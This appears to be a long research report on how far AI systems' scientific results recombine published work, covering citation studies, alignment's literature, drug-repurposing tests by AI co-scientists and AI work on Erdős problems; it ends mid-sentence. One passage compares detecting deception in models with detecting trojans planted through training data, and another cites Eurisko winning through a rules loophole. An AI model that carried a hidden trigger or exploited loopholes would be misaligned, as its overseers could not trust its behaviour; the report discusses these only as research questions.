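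Alignment is still small by these standards. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it was roughly 1,300 of about 20,000 papers. If the pattern in Chu and Evans holds for alignment, its researchers are more likely to miss useful papers from the rest of machine learning than from their own field.

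### Maps of the alignment literature

Kirchner and colleagues collected work from several media for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and found a fast-growing field with subfields emerging in parallel. The field had become hard for newcomers to understand because researchers emphasized sharing ideas quickly. A substantial portion of the work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss ideas. Citation databases cover such posts poorly, so a post could influence many people without leaving the kind of record that Ke and colleagues used.

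The most carefully measured boundary is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

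The separation is real, but less extreme than some of the numbers suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign of fragility, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. They also acknowledge that people can read and use work by researchers they never collaborate with.

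Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring what researchers read. They collected 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, and 1,775 ethics papers, and had a language model judge how far each engaged with the other field. About 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics research, and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to safety. Most of the rest mentioned the other field only superficially, and they class 95.4% of the whole set as disengaged. The model's scores at first agreed only moderately with their own. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, so the final level of agreement is a less independent check on the model.

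AI safety and AI ethics both include work on learning human values, explaining how models reach decisions and spotting flawed benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that keeping the fields apart encourages researchers in one to rediscover tools from the other without citing them, but they don't count any cases. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so safety research might benefit from evidence from affected people or deployed systems. By their count, direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but in only 11% of safety papers, which suggests that researchers in the two fields often ask different questions. These studies don't test whether the two literatures are complementary in Swanson's sense, or cover alignment's distance from economics, psychology or older machine learning.

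### Rediscoveries in interpretability research

There are some documented cases of overlooked work from older machine learning, many of them in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper argues that the safety community has reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work. He had often heard people advise junior colleagues to dive into projects and not focus much on reading. In an interpretability survey he co-wrote, only 4 of the 21 subsections consisted largely of work from the safety community.

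One of his cases concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Safety researchers described such neurons in 2017, and in 2020 called them "polysemantic" and the mixing "superposition". Other machine-learning researchers had studied the problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had built a large literature on training networks to keep concepts apart. In 2022 safety researchers introduced a component that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that each is more likely to represent one thing. AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network, had used a form of such competition ten years earlier.

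The harm from this is hard to establish. Casper thinks that two groups worked on the same problem under different names, and that the new vocabulary may have cut newcomers off from the older papers, but he doesn't identify a result that would have come sooner. He also believes that the safety researchers knew about the entanglement literature but engaged with it too little, so "rediscovery" may be too strong a word. One reader objected that reframing old ideas has value in itself, but didn't explain how. Either way, an agent that reads widely and recognises synonyms could easily have connected the two literatures. By the definitions used here, this was mostly a retrieval failure.

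Casper's comparison with program synthesis is less encouraging about what retrieval can do. To explain a network's behaviour, a researcher guesses what algorithm it has learned and then tests the guess. Making the guess is much like writing a program to match given behaviour, an old problem whose difficulty is explained in textbooks. Safety researchers had mostly explained processes simple enough for a person to work out by hand. Casper thinks that such successes won't carry over to large models, and that researchers should use existing techniques to automate the guesses. A commenter replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word, and that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper concedes that the older methods have not scaled to large problems. Reading about them earlier would have given researchers a warning and some useful tools, but they would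 still have had to find a method that scales.

The comparison between deception and trojans is more disputed. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training data and that appears when the model meets a particular trigger. Casper considers detecting and fixing deception almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing trojans, and says many safety researchers already understand the connection. A reader called this a big stretch. Methods for finding trojans look for behaviour that changes sharply on a cue, whereas deception depends on the reasoning behind an answer and may look much like honest behaviour. If the reader is right, the trojan literature would need considerable adaptation, and it might not help at all with the models people worry about most.

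People can also mistake a shared question for a rediscovery. In the same discussion, one commenter compared finite factored sets, a framework alignment researchers had developed for reasoning about cause and effect, with academic work on learning causal variables from data. Another took this to mean that academics had already covered the framework, but couldn't find it in the linked survey. The first commenter explained that the two were distinct approaches to the same question, and that anyone who ignores hundreds of people working on that question is unlikely to produce something new. That is a good reason to read the academic work, but it doesn't show that the work already contained the answer.

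### Why nobody knows how much alignment has missed

Citation records can reveal delayed recognition only after it has happened, because until then a useful paper that nobody has noticed looks the same as a useless one. Ke and colleagues started with 35.2 million papers and excluded the 12.8 million that had no citations, although one would expect the most overlooked work to be among them. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the less likely it is to attract many citations later, with the chance dropping steeply over time. This may be because most papers that stay uncited have little to offer, or because researchers stop looking at old papers, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

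Overlooking a paper is often harmless. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* counts valid work that people ignore as a loss, but treats invalid work that people ignore as irrelevant. There is some reason to think that ignoring much of the alignment literature would be no great loss. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The database's creator judged that most of the papers were not substantive and that their volume made the good ones harder to find. This is one newcomer's impression, and the same person still found the database quite helpful for starting a project, partly because some obscure papers contained good datasets.

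Work can also be useful without being cited by other researchers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The correlation between them was only 0.09, so papers that scientists discovered late were not especially likely to be discovered late by inventors. In alignment, a company might use a method for years without publishing anything that cites it.

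Alignment is also too young for the usual tests of overlooked work. One of Garfield's rules required a paper to have ten or fewer citations after ten years and ten times as many after twenty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda, won't be twenty until 2036. We therefore can't infer anything about how many good ideas people have overlooked from the absence of Sleeping Beauties among papers on language models.

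Nobody appears to have counted overlooked results in alignment. A count would need a sample of little-known papers from alignment and neighbouring fields, and a way to test whether each one helps with a current problem. *Unintentional AI safety research* proposes a systematic search of the technical AI literature for results that bear on safety, and its author knew of no such effort. The post's example is Eurisko, a program that won a national game championship in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules, long before alignment researchers studied such behaviour. A reader replied that they had been doing this kind of search, but not at all systematically.

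The database of nearly 4,000 papers is a step in that direction, but its creator built it mainly by taking about 350 known safety papers and adding others that cited at least three of them. This process would miss a psychology or economics paper that cites no safety research, however useful the paper's method might be.

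## Laboratory tests of hypotheses that AI systems drew from the biomedical literature

Systems built on language models allow a more direct test than citation records do of what remains to be discovered in the published literature. The system reads papers and proposes a hypothesis that follows from them, and scientists then test it in the laboratory. Unlike Swanson's programs, these systems also write the argument that connects the papers and rank it against competing arguments.

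Most of the tests concern new uses for existing drugs, which researchers have often been slow to find. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. Researchers had described how the drug acts by 2010, and the protection follows directly from that, but they discovered the protection only ten years later, by screening large numbers of drugs.

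### Leukaemia and liver drugs from Google's AI co-scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on the Gemini model. A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by debating with itself. Another criticises the drafts and searches the web for problems. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and adjusts their ratings after each comparison, as in chess. A fourth rewrites hypotheses to improve them, and the comparisons continue.

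Across 203 research goals, ratings of the system's output rose the longer it ran, but the system produced those ratings itself. On 11 goals, the experts who set them rated its output an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They judged novelty from their own knowledge, and Gupta and Pruthi's results are a reason not to rely on such scores.

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues restricted the system to 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five from 30 of its top-ranked hypotheses. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The best was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It halved growth in most of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while a control line of cells without leukaemia required a much higher concentration.

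Doctors had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients in a phase II trial, which found limited benefit in people who had been through many other treatments. Co-Scientist's new idea was to use it as part of the first treatment instead. When the researchers later asked for a more detailed clinical analysis, the system singled out frail patients who had already had many treatments. This group seems very similar to the one in which the drug had shown limited benefit.

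For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia line and at 180 nanomolar in the control cells, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. The other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of the four were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells.

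Gottweis and colleagues call KIRA6 "completely novel" in a figure caption. Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea only moderately novel, because KIRA6 blocks a protein that other researchers had already explored as a target in leukaemia, though not with this compound. The system's rating seems more accurate, and the idea counts as an adaptation in the terms used here.

The liver study has a better comparison. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew miniature human livers from stem cells and added a protein that causes scarring. They measured how much scarring each drug prevented, with controls that got either no protein or the protein alone. They had asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence, and it suggested three kinds of target. This took a single prompt,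 according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. One of the scientists picked two more targets from the literature.

Drugs against two of the system's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. The drug for the third didn't work and was toxic, and neither of the scientist's choices worked. This comparison is very small, with one person on the human side, but the leukaemia tests had no comparison group at all, so nobody can tell how often drugs picked at random from the same list would have done as well.

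One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, but they also cite studies in which it suppressed scar-forming liver cells in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. So most of the finding was already published, and only the test in human tissue was new. Picking the right published lead still has some value, since one of the scientist's two failed targets also had support from studies in two mouse models.

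### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns pieces of bacterial DNA that spread by hijacking viruses. These particular pieces carry instructions for a virus's head but not for its tail, which a virus needs to enter a bacterium. Yet they appear in many species, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. It took José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London years to find that the heads attach to tails from a variety of viruses. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* presents their account.

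Because validating a new hypothesis can take decades, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, 2025) gave an AI system a question whose answer experimenters had already found but not yet published. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched that answer.

In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says that the system proposed the same hypothesis his team had reached through years of work. This comparison overstates the system's achievement a little, because the team also had to choose the question and establish that the answer was right. The team already knew that the question had a good answer when it gave the system the question.

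The main objection is that a key part of the answer had already been published. The team's 2023 paper showed that these elements take tails from viruses, and the system received that paper along with the question. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how the elements reach other species. The system may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumed restriction that had misled the researchers.

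Penadés accepts most of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system put the bits together. That is recombination as defined here, and he considers it valuable. He also says that the system offered four other hypotheses, all of which made sense, and that his team began working on one it had never thought of. If that one holds up, it will be better evidence of an original contribution than the hypothesis that made the news, because the people who knew the subject best had missed it.

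### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it suggests. It has two literature agents, Crow for short summaries and Falcon for long ones, and a data-analysis agent called Finch. Ghareeb and colleagues tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments.

Robin first reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test that could model it. A language model compared these in pairs, and the top-ranked cause was a loss of phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs and compounds that might improve phagocytosis. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the language model compared the reports.

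To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Robin gives every candidate a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

For thirty candidates, Robin compares 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, and finds the strengths that best fit the results. A candidate with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten were also in the human experts' top ten, but the developers had derived the model's instructions from experts' choices, so some agreement was built in. When shown a pair again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

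People did the laboratory work. They added fluorescent beads to human retinal cells and measured how many the cells swallowed, using cells treated only with the solvent DMSO as a control. One of the first five candidates, a ROCK inhibitor called Y-27632, increased the uptake. Robin then proposed a second round of drugs. The best of the ten that the team tested was another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

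It is less clear how much better ripasudil was than Y-27632. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, whereas a person analysing the same data got 1.75-fold. Later coverage of the study gives 1.89-fold for the automated analysis, so the first figure was probably much too high. The team also tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses. There seems to be reasonably good evidence that ripasudil increases uptake, but only weak evidence that the second round improved on the first.

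Ghareeb and colleagues traced the original idea to a single paper that Robin had read, which reported that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in human retinal cells that performed it poorly. Their reference list also includes a 2021 paper whose title states that ROCK inhibition restores phagocytosis in retinal cells lacking a particular receptor. Other papers linked poor phagocytosis to macular degeneration. This is nearly a textbook case of the ABC model, with phagocytosis as the shared term.

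Readers soon pointed out that researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration, including in a 2017 review. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who was not involved, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the value of the work depends on whether the hypothesis was new, and that he thought anyone in the field would have recognised it as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that the earlier proposals concerned other eye diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and that to its knowledge nobody had proposed the drugs for the dry form. It conceded that the idea was not a "move 37", the kind of bold and original leap associated with Google DeepMind's Go program. Andrew White, a co-founder, said that people were calling the idea obvious in retrospect, which he took as a compliment.

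The specific pairing seems to be new, but an eye specialist who had read the two relevant papers could have made it quickly.

In a May 2026 update to their post *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report that Robin's work has now appeared in *Nature* and includes tests in primary human retinal stem cells. Robin had also suggested KL001, an experimental compound that would improve phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. The developers know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism for the disease, or of any use of the compound in people. KL001 is further from the existing literature than ripasudil, which gives Robin a somewhat stronger claim to novelty, although the claim again depends on how well the developers searched.

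### How accurate Kosmos is when it interprets

Several of the same researchers built Kosmos. It starts with a dataset and a broad objective instead of the name of a disease, then runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses, summarises the results in a shared record that the developers call a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis.

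Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one against their own analysis or the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper gives percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Checked | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
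| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

"Synthesis" here means an interpretation that draws on both the data and the literature. An exact test comparing these statements with the other two kinds gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the gap is probably real, but 19 statements from three reports are too few to determine its size. There is also no human baseline, and scientists' interpretations may well be wrong more often than their calculations too.

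With those reservations, this is the most direct evidence available on whether synthesis is the easy part, and it suggests that only some of it is. Kosmos was fairly good at reporting what papers had found, but much worse at working out what a new result and the existing papers jointly imply. Assessing whether a model is safe consists mostly of the second task. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the absolute figures are probably out of date, but models may still be better at the first task than the second.

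One of Kosmos's successes shows how such an error can happen. Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Like the original team, it concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its effect sizes matched the team's almost perfectly, as expected given that both used the same data. Its calculations were right, but Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch. The data could not support that conclusion, because they recorded only how much of each substance was present at one time, and settling the question would take measurements over time.

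Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries and say that three reproduce existing findings and four are new. By their own account, two of the four add new support for known discoveries, one is a method of analysis, and only one, a mechanism of ageing in neurons, is a discovery that no human researcher had made. Domain experts corroborated all seven through independent analysis, which is a weaker check than a new experiment.

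### A T-cell puzzle and newer systems

A general-purpose model can also make such connections in conversation with one scientist. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how the immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed the model unpublished data on human T cells that his laboratory had briefly exposed to 2-deoxyglucose. Researchers mostly use this compound to stop cells from burning sugar, but GPT-5 proposed that the results came from its disrupting the way cells attach sugar chains to their proteins. The model suggested adding the sugar mannose as a test, and experimental evidence supported its explanation.

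Biochemists already knew that 2-deoxyglucose could do this. The model used that knowledge to explain a puzzle in immunology, so this is also a modest case of recombination. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, and they chose the cases as examples of fruitful collaboration, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model suggests plausible but wrong mechanisms.

Automated laboratories could eventually supply those failures. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an upgrade to Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Eve can now use language models and automated reasoning to identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with little human help. If people no longer choose which few ideas to test, the record should include many more failed ideas.

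Other new systems still produce hypotheses without testing them in the laboratory. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* presents a team of agents that analysed 55,984 clinical trials and proposed a treatment strategy for lung cancer, and its developers say that the hypotheses need further testing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. Each biological test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, whereas a program can check thousands of candidates in mathematics at almost no cost.

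### Why a successful experiment doesn't show that an idea is new

An experiment can show that a hypothesis is useful, but it can't show that the hypothesis is new. Retinal cells would respond to ripasudil the same way even if someone had proposed the drug ten years ago. Judging novelty requires a search of earlier work, and the systems' own searches have gaps. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss a paywalled paper that already proposed the same hypothesis.

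Hypotheses that succeed in the laboratory may even be slightly less likely to be novel. In the leukaemia tests, three of the five drugs from the first round worked, and at least some of those had earlier evidence behind them. When the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier evidence, only one of three worked. The numbers are tiny, but a lower success rate for untested ideas makes sense, because a partly tested idea is more likely to work. A developer who wants a high success rate therefore has a reason to stay close to the literature. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that".

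According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), results like Co-Scientist's justify the claim that the system, with expert guidance, generated candidates that were supported by in vitro tests, but not that it found a treatment. Binimetinib had already done poorly in one group of patients, and Robin's tests of ripasudil included no patients with dry macular degeneration.

Someone who needs a treatment has little reason to care whether the idea was new, but novelty matters a great deal for predicting what these systems could do when the findings they would need to combine have not been published. Nearly all the confirmed hypotheses came from areas where those findings were already published.

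## AI and open problems in mathematics: solutions found in print and solutions that were new

In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website ErdosProblems.com listed as open. Some people at first announced this as new mathematics. The website collects questions from Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. The mathematician Thomas Bloom launched it in 2023, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 41% of them as solved.

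A problem counted as "open" on this list if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). This is weaker than the usual meaning in mathematics, since it does not imply that anyone had tried to solve the problem. The list therefore mixed hard problems with forgotten ones, which makes it useful for comparing synthesis with new work. People can check whether a solution is correct and, separately, whether someone had already published it.

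### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, checks them with a separate verifier and revises them. It returned 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, cut these to 27. Specialists examined those 27, asking outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new, and this left 13.

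The team could give a definite grade to 200 of the 212 answers, and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the site or Erdős himself had misstated the problem in a way that made it too easy. More often, Aletheia used the wrong definition of an ambiguous term because it had not been given the site's definitions.

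| What happened | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Aletheia found the first known solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia solved the problem, and people then found an earlier solution | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Of Aletheia's 13 solutions, 9 already existed and 4 were new, as far as anyone could tell. An earlier version of the paper gave 8 and 5, and *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), still gives those numbers. The count changed on 5 February 2026 because Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to the site, had noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 was the same as one he had posted there on 20 November 2025, in a comment on a nearly identical question. Aletheia's logs showed that it had not opened that page, and the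 comment was too recent to be in its training data. Aletheia therefore seems to have worked out the argument independently, although van Doorn had posted it first.

The team's count of new solutions had already fallen several times, and at one stage it was nine. Every reduction came from checking the literature, not from errors in the proofs. Checking the mathematics took the team less time than establishing whether a solution was already in print and whether it answered the intended question.

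Problem 397, from 1980, shows how easy an open problem can be. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose k things from 2k. Erdős and a co-author asked whether only finitely many products of some of these numbers equal a product of others. Aletheia found a formula that gives a new example for every whole number from 3 up. In the first example, the coefficients for 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49. People later found nearly the same question in a 2012 selection test for China's high-school olympiad team.

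Problem 1089 is harder to classify. A 1981 paper answers it in a passing remark, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's reasoning never mentions that paper but mentions its sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They could check which pages Aletheia opened but not what the model had learned in training, so retrieval is hard to distinguish from independent rediscovery even with complete logs.

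The companion paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) rates the novelty of three of the four new solutions as negligible and that of the fourth, to problem 1051, as minor. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Problem 1040 has two parts, and Aletheia settled the first with a simple pair of examples. It got the second part wrong by relying on a published theorem that needed extra assumptions, and Kosmos made similar errors in biology.

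Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the four problems, except perhaps 1051. In their view, the problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, so they mainly lacked attention, as with fish oil.

### The community register

A larger record is the wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao set up to track AI work on the Erdős problems. Its last data are from 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each of the wiki's categories. The first three rows below cover solutions in which the wiki's editors judged human involvement to be insignificant, and the percentages are shares of those three rows' total.

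| What the AI system did | Problems | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved it, and nobody has found comparable literature | 57 | 48% |
| Solved it, and people found comparable literature afterwards | 24 | 20% |
| Solved it by building on known literature | 37 | 31% |
| Searched for earlier or related literature | 77 | – |

By this count, slightly under half of the solutions had no known counterpart in print. The share was similar in the DeepMind study, where 4 of 8 solutions were new, excluding the five problems for which Aletheia simply found a published solution. Including the register's 77 literature searches would lower its share of new solutions to 29%, although some of those searches may have found only related work.

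I would be wary of quoting the 48% as an estimate. A problem can appear in more than one row, so the total of 118 may count some problems twice. The rows also mix complete solutions with partial, unverified and incorrect ones.

The count in the first row is also likely to fall as people find earlier work. In the DeepMind study, the number of new solutions fell from nine to four. The same proportional drop would cut the register's 57 to about 25, or 21% of the total. The real drop is probably smaller, because the register's entries had already had more public scrutiny.

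The register also leaves out failures. Suppose people had tried AI systems on 600 problems and got these 118 results. The other 482 might need new ideas, or only a better search or more computing time, and the register wouldn't show which. The problems that AI systems solve first are likely to be those closest to existing work, so synthesis probably accounts for a larger share of the solved problems than it would of all the problems that mathematicians care about.

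### From copying to recombining

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often don't say how far earlier literature had contaminated a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is in the model's training data and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

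In this report's terms, the spectrum runs from retrieval through adaptation to recombination, and even recombination is literature synthesis. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to a known method. Showing that a system had a new insight therefore requires a close analysis of its proof, because solving a hard problem is not enough evidence.

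### How the picture changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, AI systems were mostly solving minor Erdős problems with known methods. By the end of November, they had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the main results with their dates.

The first new solution to attract wide attention concerned unit distances. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than n. For large n, it would stay below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It constructed counterexamples using number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions, and a Golod–Shafarevich argument, an established tool of algebra. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof.

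The proof's main tools were already known, but they came from a different field than the problem. By the definitions used here, the proof looks like recombination. Yet many mathematicians think the method is novel enough for a top journal. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, counts the result among three solutions that mark a watershed. A few days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which suggests that a system that knew both fields well could find the connection.

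Aletheia had done something similar on a smaller scale. Three number theorists could calculate certain constants, called eigenweights, only in particular cases. Aletheia calculated them in general, with no human help, by using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that the number theorists did not know. These cases are evidence against treating recombination as a minor form of research. An agent that only recombined existing work could still produce major results if the necessary results and methods were already available.

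The origin of other results is harder to establish. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, and researchers in the area said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A literature search could not settle that. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after trying about 4,000 problems. It soon withdrew three of them because of a shared sign error. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* commits the company to better citations in future releases, which would make it easier to see which ideas in the proofs come from earlier work.

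The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. In September, OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. The official prize problem allows such a force, but Liu considers this version easier and less interesting than the one without it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the unforced case.

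People disputed the credit for the September result, and Buckmaster had announced related work with Alpöge at about the same time. The November proof had two human authors who already knew the subject, so even a clear account of its ideas might not show which ones came from the AI system. Neither proof can yet be placed with confidence on the spectrum from literature synthesis to new insight.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long known that none has real part 1 or more, but could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's October release included a quasi-Riemann result, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8 for the zeta function and related functions. Six weeks later, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with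 Claude.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with a short explanatory note. The formal proof establishes that the theorem is true, but in a proof that long it is hard to tell which steps were new. To decide whether it needed a new concept, mathematicians will have to extract the central argument and compare it with earlier attempts.

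### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open on his site in August 2026, as a fairer test than a list of announcements. He picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

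A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, two earlier GPT models and two versions of Claude Fable, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The researchers tried 56 of the other conjectures between two and five times each without success. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. They also go out of date quickly, as only the newest of the five models solved any of the conjectures.

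Bloom expected that a solution to one of these problems would, with high probability, contain important new ideas. He has written brief explanations of all five proofs:

- **Problem 1** asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 are one such set. Erdős, who first worked on this in 1931, thought that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra used linear algebra to show that the fraction can be as small as one likes.
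- **Problem 74** concerns networks that become two-colourable after the removal of very few links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of them would still need infinitely many colours. The model showed that three colours are enough if the number of removed links grows slowly enough. The argument is elementary.
- **Problem 126** asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of size n. The known lower bound, from 1934, grew like the logarithm of n. The model raised it to the square root of n by elementary methods.
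- **Problem 548** has a surprisingly short proof, described below.
- **Problem 571** concerns how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five proofs, and says it will take time to understand how it relates to the substantial earlier work.

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed circuits. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points, provided that n is at least k. The proof counts the same thing in two ways:

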